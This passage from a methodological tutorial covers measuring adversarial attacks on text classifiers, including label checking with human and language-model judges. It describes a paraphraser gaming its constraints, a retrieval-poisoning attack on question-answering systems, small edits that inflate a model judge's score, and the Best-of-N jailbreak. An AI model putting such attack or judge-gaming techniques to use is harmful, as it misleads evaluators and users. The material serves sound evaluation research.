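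Combining several constraints doesn't stop a search from exploiting their gaps. When Roth and colleagues trained their paraphraser to fool a classifier, they required each paraphrase to meet three conditions:

- an inference model gives less than a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original
- sentence similarity is at least 0.8
- a language model gives at least a 50% probability that the sentence is acceptable English

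During training, the paraphraser learned to score well without producing good paraphrases. It cut sentences to a few words and added softening phrases such as "nonetheless", so the researchers added rules against both. It also inserted phone numbers, repeated "and" at the end of a sentence and turned "fails to hit" into "fails to fail to hit". All five rules were in place for the human check described earlier, in which only 59% of the labels were still correct.

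### Synonym lists and certified robustness

A fixed list of permitted synonyms for each word makes it possible to prove that a model resists every combination of them. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), with lists based on those of the genetic attack, which contain up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word. They defined the permitted replacements relative to the original text and allowed each word to change only once, so the text can't move further from the original through a chain of synonyms. At test time, they also used a language model to remove replacements that made the text much less probable.

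A median IMDB review still has about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to test. Jia and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation to compute a range that contains every possible output. In a toy example, each word has two coordinates and adds (2 × first coordinate − second coordinate) to the score. A total above 0 means "positive". The review is "great film", where "great" can become "good" or "fine", and "film" can become "movie".

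| Word | Coordinates | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 |
| good | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| fine | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| film | (0.0, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| movie | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.4 |

The method records only the range of each coordinate. For the first word, the lowest first coordinate is 0.4 and the highest second coordinate is 0.3, so the word contributes at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The second word contributes at least −0.4. The total is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that all six versions are positive. The true minimum is 0.2, for "fine movie". The bound is lower because no permitted first word has both 0.4 and 0.3 as its coordinates, but this kind of error can only make the bound too low, so it cannot lead to a false proof.

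A real network passes such ranges through every layer. Jia and colleagues also trained their models to keep the ranges narrow. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. "Certified" means the proof covers every permitted version of the review.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Extra copies with random synonyms | 35.2% | 0.3% |
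| Training for certification | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last model's true accuracy over all permitted versions must be between 74.2%, the lower limit from the proof, and 75.0%, the upper limit from the genetic attack. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

The certificate guarantees only that the model keeps the original label. If the lists allow "riveting" to become "baffling" and "romantic" to become "sappy", a certified model must still call the altered review positive, even if that answer is now wrong. Jia and colleagues relied on an earlier human evaluation of the genetic attack to support the quality of the lists, but the judges recruited by Morris and colleagues rated that attack's examples poorly. Chains of replacements, which Jia and colleagues ruled out, may partly explain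 the poor ratings.

They also showed that such chains can connect words with opposite meanings. When they grouped words linked by any chain of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The method is also hard to apply to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to be useful for BERT, because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. Its own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, but a better proof still doesn't correct errors in the synonym list.

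### Templates with known answers

Another way to avoid checking altered text is to build new sentences whose labels are known in advance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a method and software tool for this. One template is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." Filling it with "didn't", "love" and "food" gives "I didn't love the food", which is negative. Every other combination is also negative if the word lists are right.

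With three negations, four verbs and five things, the template produces 60 sentences from 12 list entries. People check the entries instead of the sentences. CheckList can also use a language model to generate suggestions, but someone still has to sort them. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions included "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret".

CheckList's two other types of test alter existing text. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer the same, such as replacing one place name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive. Neither type needs a gold label, because both compare the model's answers before and after the change. An invariance failure shows that the model is inconsistent but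 not which answer was wrong, so the failure rate on these tests isn't an attack success rate.

In tests that Ribeiro and colleagues first ran in 2019, three commercial sentiment services failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A RoBERTa classifier failed on 7.2%. Across the five systems tested, changing place names altered the answers on 6% to 21% of messages.

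Even when the correct answer is known, scoring a model against it can depend on a convention. RoBERTa failed on 95.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. Its training data contained only positive and negative labels, so the researchers counted its answer as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The high failure rate is therefore partly due to the lack of neutral examples in training.

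Templates are harder to write for inference, where the answer can depend on several steps of reasoning. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) applies CheckList to this task and reports human labels for representative templates, with a confidence value for each. Wang and colleagues add that templates need linguistic experts and rarely transfer to other tasks. Like ANLI, templates can't be used to measure the effect of small changes to real text, and their sentences are usually simple.

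### Distracting sentences

Reading comprehension allows another approach, because the correct answer depends on a specific question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the original paragraph unchanged and added a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Their main method, AddSent, works in four steps:

1. **Change the question.** "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
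2. **Invent an answer of the right type.** Here it is "Central Park".
3. **Combine them.** "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Ask people to correct and filter the result.** Five crowd workers each edit the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the correct answer.

AddSent then uses the approved sentence that causes the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random, so it doesn't need to query the model. AddAny skips human checks and searches common words and words from the question for any ten that mislead the model. AddCommon does the same with common words only. The table shows the average F1 of four models, where F1 measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

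| Added text | Checked by crowd workers | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7% |
| AddOneSent | Yes | 43.4% |
| AddSent | Yes | 31.3% |
| AddCommon | No | 46.1% |
| AddAny | No | 6.7% |

The unchecked text surprisingly rarely conflicted with the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 of one model's failures on AddAny and found no conflicts, probably because ten unrelated words rarely form a statement. By the sampling rule used earlier, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Among 100 AddSent failures, they found one conflicting sentence, which arose because the program had barely changed the question, replacing "Muslim" with "Islamic".

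People's F1 fell from 92.6% on the original paragraphs to 89.2% with AddOneSent and 79.5% with AddSent. The AddSent drop is larger partly because people were scored on the worst of up to five versions, which gave them more chances to make an ordinary mistake. Only 27.3% of people's new errors on AddSent came from choosing words in the added sentence.

This approach works less well for film reviews, because an added sentence may express an opinion, as a meaningful trigger may. It also tests only whether the model can tell a relevant sentence from one that shares its words.

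### Wrong labels in adversarial training

Developers often add adversarial examples to a model's training data to make it more robust. If a constraint fails to exclude an example whose correct label has changed, training on that example with its original label can teach the model to ignore words that matter, as with the sentiment triggers described earlier.

Morris and colleagues compared training on adversarial examples from TextFooler and from its adjusted version, TFAdjusted. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They trained BERT on the original data plus each set, averaging over five runs. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary text, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

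Wrong labels are a plausible reason for the difference. If 30% of TextFooler's labels were wrong, 2,215 of the 16,977 training examples, or 13%, would have a wrong label from the attack. If 10% of TFAdjusted's were wrong, the share would be below 1%. These error rates are hypothetical, and TextFooler also added nine times as many examples as TFAdjusted, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of the amount of altered text.

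Neither set significantly changed how well the model resisted new attacks. Results varied widely between runs, and if Jin and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, this variation may explain the improvement they reported.

Hauser and colleagues had mixed results with much larger sets. Adding 103,026 TextFooler examples to the AG News training data cut the attack's success from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp, where they added 179,335, success rose slightly, from 90.5% to 95.1%. Another method needed less computation. It replaced up to 40% of the important words with random neighbours during training, and lowered success to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

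A lower attack success rate after such training can be misleading, though. A classifier that has learned to ignore "baffling" will resist an attack that inserts the word, and the attack program will record this as greater robustness. Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the problem either, because most reviews contain other evidence of the writer's opinion. Items edited so that their correct label changes, like those written by Gardner and colleagues, would show whether the model still responds to such words.

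Correct labels don't guarantee useful training either. Jia and Liang trained a model on AddSent's sentences before any human correction, and its F1 under that attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the attack to use different invented answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for the original model, so it had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the invented answers used in the first attack.

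## Using language models as label checkers and correcting the reported rate

Automatic constraints only compare an altered text with its original. A language model can read the altered text and choose a label, as human voters do. If that label matches the gold label, the example counts as valid. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 labelled text for about a twentieth of the cost of hired annotators. At that price, a tester could check every apparent success, if the labels are reliable enough.

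Researchers have used models this way since at least 2023. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), both people and GPT-4 rated the paper's own altered texts well above those from earlier attacks. But people and GPT-4 can agree on which attack is better and still disagree about many individual examples. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues used language models to judge whether altered texts are valid and to improve them.

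### Replacing votes or screening them

A model can replace the voters completely, or it can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Tsymbalov describes a screening system for a company's support chat, where a classifier assigns each customer message to one of about 250 intents, such as asking for a price. A language model is given the message and the predicted intent, and outputs "1" if they match or "0" if they don't. If neither answer's probability reaches a threshold, a human annotator decides.

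Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and accuracy is the share of those decisions that are correct. With 80% coverage and 95% accuracy, the model decides 76% of all cases correctly and 4% wrongly, and people read the other 20%.

Tsymbalov tested a language model against expert labels on 18,000 yes-or-no judgements and 12,000 choices among five intents. The model had to match or beat the company's regular annotators on every metric before it could replace them. It did better when it answered with a single token than when it wrote out its reasoning first.

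These were ordinary customer messages. On adversarial text, a model can be confidently wrong, so people should also read a random sample of the cases it was sure about.

### When the alteration fools the checker too

Attacks often transfer between models, so an alteration that misleads the classifier under test may also mislead the checker. In the earlier example, changing "film" to "films" made a classifier label a negative review positive. A checker with the same weakness would also label it positive and reject the example as one whose correct label had changed, so a real failure would go uncounted. In the extreme case, a classifier used to check its own errors would reject all of them, leaving a confirmed failure rate of zero.

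A checker can also wrongly accept an example whose correct label has changed. It may miss the changed word or repeat the old label because the prompt includes it.

The label figures from *LBA* mentioned earlier could contain both kinds of mistake, because GPT-4o did the checking.

Mistakes that the checker shares with a classifier are especially harmful when a test compares models. Suppose an attack succeeds on 500 of 1,000 inputs for each of two classifiers, and 325 of each set of 500 adversarial examples are valid. The checker accepts 30% of the invalid examples. It accepts 95% of the valid examples that fooled classifier A but only 70% of those that fooled classifier B, because it shares some of B's weaknesses.

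| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid examples accepted | 309 | 228 |
| Invalid examples accepted | 52 | 52 |
| Failure rate according to the checker | 36% | 28% |
| True failure rate | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Classifier B looks more robust only because it resembles the checker. A checker from a different model family may reduce this problem, but only a comparison with human labels can show whether it does.

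Using the checker inside the attack creates another problem, because an attack that keeps trying alterations until one passes gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. If the checker has a 30% chance of accepting each invalid example and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A checker that guided the search therefore shouldn't also measure the final result.

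Attackers can also target a checker. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) shows a tiny text change that raises a model judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), changing only the prompt template can shift judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

### Checking an input and judging a response

The label check determines whether the gold label is still correct for an altered input. Other attacks are meant to make a model give a false or harmful response, so the checker has to judge the response instead. A language model may do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

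*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that look up documents before answering a question. It plants documents containing false information, but the correct answer to the question stays the same. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the response gives the attacker's wrong answer. The researchers tested this judge against the majority vote of three people, who judged each response to 100 questions under seven defences.

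The judge agreed with people on 93.29% of its decisions about whether the attack had succeeded. The paper also reports 96.43% agreement on a separate decision about whether the response gave the correct answer. The published totals for attack success imply the following counts.

| | People: attack succeeded | People: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: attack succeeded | 396 | 27 |
| Judge: attack failed | 20 | 257 |

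The judge recognised 95% of the real successes and counted 9.5% of the failures as successes. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average success rate was 60.4% using the judge's labels and 59.4% using human labels.

Overall agreement can hide a much higher error rate on one kind of case. Under the Isolation Forest defence, agreement was 89%, but the judge counted 7 of the 28 failed attacks (25%) as successes. Similarly, where agreement was 96.43%, the judge missed 19 of 164 correct answers (12%). Correct answers were rare, so those misses hardly affected overall agreement.

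*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges of harmful responses. Its researchers ran five attacks on four language models and collected human ratings for 6,642 responses. They tested four judges published by other groups for this purpose: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered harmful requests.

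The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. People rated only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The human raters also counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work, and some judges may define harm differently. None of the four judges is a current general-purpose model.

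StrongREJECT itself did badly. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%. (The text gives these counts but attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

A judge's false alarms can inflate the reported success rate of an attack called Best-of-N. The attack tries up to 10,000 random character-level variations of a request and keeps the response that the judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

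Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers also tested the remaining judge on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, its accuracy should have stayed about the same, but for three of the judges it fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. A panel of similar models can therefore make the same mistake together.

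Jung and colleagues gave their judge an easier task, since each question had a known correct answer and a known wrong one. A judge checking the sentiment of an altered review also chooses from a short list of labels, but the altered text may have been selected because it confuses models, so neither study's agreement rate is a safe estimate for that check.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

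Suppose annotators A and B call a review positive, C calls it negative, and the model calls it positive.

| Person left out | Remaining labels | Model's agreement | Person's agreement | Closer to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive, negative | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| B | Positive, negative | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| C | Positive, positive | 100% | 0% | Model |

The test repeats this comparison for every example and counts a tie in favour of both sides. For each annotator, it then calculates:

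- ρ_f, the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as the person
- ρ_h, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model

The model beats that annotator if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance the tester chooses for the lower cost of using a model. Suppose the model is closer on 12 of 100 examples, the person is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so ρ_f is 0.92 and ρ_h is 0.88. With ε = 0.1, ρ_f has to be significantly greater than 0.78. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the model beats the annotator.

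The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models, Mistral-v3 and Llama-3.1. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, while step-by-step reasoning and combining several answers didn't bring similar gains. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

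The test can pass a useless label checker when few labels have changed. Suppose 90 of 100 altered texts are still valid, three annotators are each right 89% of the time, and the checker approves everything. When one annotator is left out and compared with the checker, the checker would be closer to the other two annotators on about eight texts, and the left-out annotator would be closer on about seven. With ε = 0.1, the expected p-value is about 0.003, so the checker would probably beat all three annotators.

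Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of their test for unbalanced labels. Testers can also report the checker's acceptance rates for valid and invalid examples separately, which would reveal a checker that accepts everything. The test examples should come from the attack's apparent successes, because a checker that does well on unaltered reviews may still fail on altered ones.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

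Those two acceptance rates also make it possible to correct the checker's total. Let v be the true share of valid examples, s the share of valid examples the checker accepts, and u the share of invalid examples it accepts. The overall share it accepts is:

a = s × v + u × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives:

v = (a − u) / (s − u)

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of valid examples, 30% of invalid examples and 80% of all the examples in a test. Then v = (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 77%. For 1,000 apparent successes, the expected counts are:

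| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 731 | 69 | 800 |
| Rejected | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Total | 769 | 231 | 1,000 |

About 9% of the accepted examples are invalid (69 of 800), and 19% of the rejected ones are valid (38 of 200). The correction gives a better estimate of the total but doesn't identify which examples are wrong. Anyone who wants to publish the accepted examples as a test set still needs people to read them.

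The corrected rate depends heavily on s and u. If the alterations also fool the checker, so that it accepts only 85% of valid examples, the same 80% total implies that 91% are valid. Rates measured on unaltered text can therefore give the wrong correction. Rates from another attack can too, because a checker might recognise typos easily but miss a harmful one-word change.

The rates are themselves estimates. If testers measured the 30% on only 50 invalid examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. With that uncertainty alone, the share of valid examples could be from about 71% to 80%.

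A better checker makes the correction more stable. With acceptance rates of 95% and 30%, a one-point error in the overall share changes the estimate by about 1.5 points. With rates of 55% and 45%, the same error changes it by 10 points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the checker's answers contain no information about validity. A result below 0% or above 100% usually means that s and u don't fit the examples.

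*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive results that people confirm. Precision changes with the share of valid examples. It is 91% in the table above, but if only 30% of the examples were valid, as can happen with a stronger classifier, the same judge's precision would be 58%. Testers therefore need to measure precision again for every model and attack. The acceptance rates s and u may carry over better, but shared weaknesses can change them too.

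### Why a small human sample is still worth having

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often mistakes in model labels lead to wrong research conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and half for the smaller ones. The error rate approached 70% for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

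These were social science texts, so the percentages don't apply directly to adversarial examples. But a claim that one attack produces more valid examples than another is also a comparison between two groups of labelled texts, and it can fail in the same way.

Testers can also get a false result by trying several prompts and reporting only one. Baumann and colleagues looked at cases with no real difference between groups. In 94.4% of them, they could still produce a statistically significant difference by choosing among their models and a few rewordings of the prompt. They recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

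With only 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of tests found a difference that didn't exist. Mixing human and model labels without correcting for the model's mistakes raised this to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the intended level, but they increased the share of real differences that the tests missed by up to 60 percentage points. A small human sample therefore protects well against falsely claiming that two attacks differ, but may be too small to detect a real difference.

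### Reporting a partly checked result

Suppose a classifier originally gets 1,000 inputs right, and an attack succeeds on 500 of them. People check a random 200 of the successes and find 130 valid, or 65%. The estimated share of the 1,000 inputs with a confirmed failure is:

(500 / 1,000) × (130 / 200) = 32.5%

The 95% interval is roughly 29% to 36% if the 1,000 inputs are a sample of all the texts the classifier might receive. For these 1,000 inputs alone, it narrows to about 30% to 35%, because people have already read 40% of the successes.

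People have confirmed only 130 of the estimated 325 failures. The other 195 are inferred from the sample, and a report should list the two numbers separately. The inference requires a random sample, because the first 200 successes the attack found may be the easiest ones and may not represent the rest. Without any assumption about the 300 unread examples, the failure rate could be anywhere from 13% (if none of them are valid) to 43% (if all of them are).

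Using a language model as a label checker can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the model checks all 500 successes and accepts 370, or 74%. It accepts 145 of the 200 that people also checked, or 72.5%, while people found 65% valid, so it overestimates the valid share by 7.5 percentage points on that sample. Subtracting this from its overall result gives 74% − 7.5% = 66.5%, and the estimated failure rate becomes 33%.

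If the checker accepted 124 of the 130 valid examples and 21 of the 70 invalid ones, the margin of error for these 1,000 inputs falls from 2.6 to 1.9 percentage points. This method doesn't require error rates from another test, because the human-labeled sample measures the checker's bias directly. A poor checker won't reduce the margin and may increase it.

Human votes also contain mistakes, and the same correction formula can estimate their effect. Suppose the four-of-five rule accepts 65% of a sample. With the earlier pass rates for sentiment, the true share of valid texts is about 72% if all the invalid texts are reversed and 64% if they are all muddled.

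### What a report should state

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the failure rate and judge the label check. A report should therefore state:

- how many inputs the model originally got right, and how many of those the attack changed
- how many successes people read, and how the testers chose them
- what question the annotators answered, whether they saw the original text, and how many votes an example needed
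- how many examples kept their label, changed it or had no clear label
- how often the same annotators chose the gold label on unaltered texts
- the checker's exact model version, prompt and threshold, along with any other settings the testers tried
- how often the checker accepted valid and invalid examples from this attack, with the number of each
- whether the attack used the checker during its search
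- the number of confirmed failures, the estimated rate, and a 95% interval with an explanation of what it covers

For the example with 200 human checks, the main result fits in a few sentences:

> The attack changed 500 of 1,000 originally correct predictions (50%). Five annotators labelled a random 200 of the 500 altered texts without seeing the originals. For 130 of the 200, at least four annotators chose the original label. The estimated rate of confirmed failures is 32.5% (95% interval 29% to 36%, treating the inputs as a sample).
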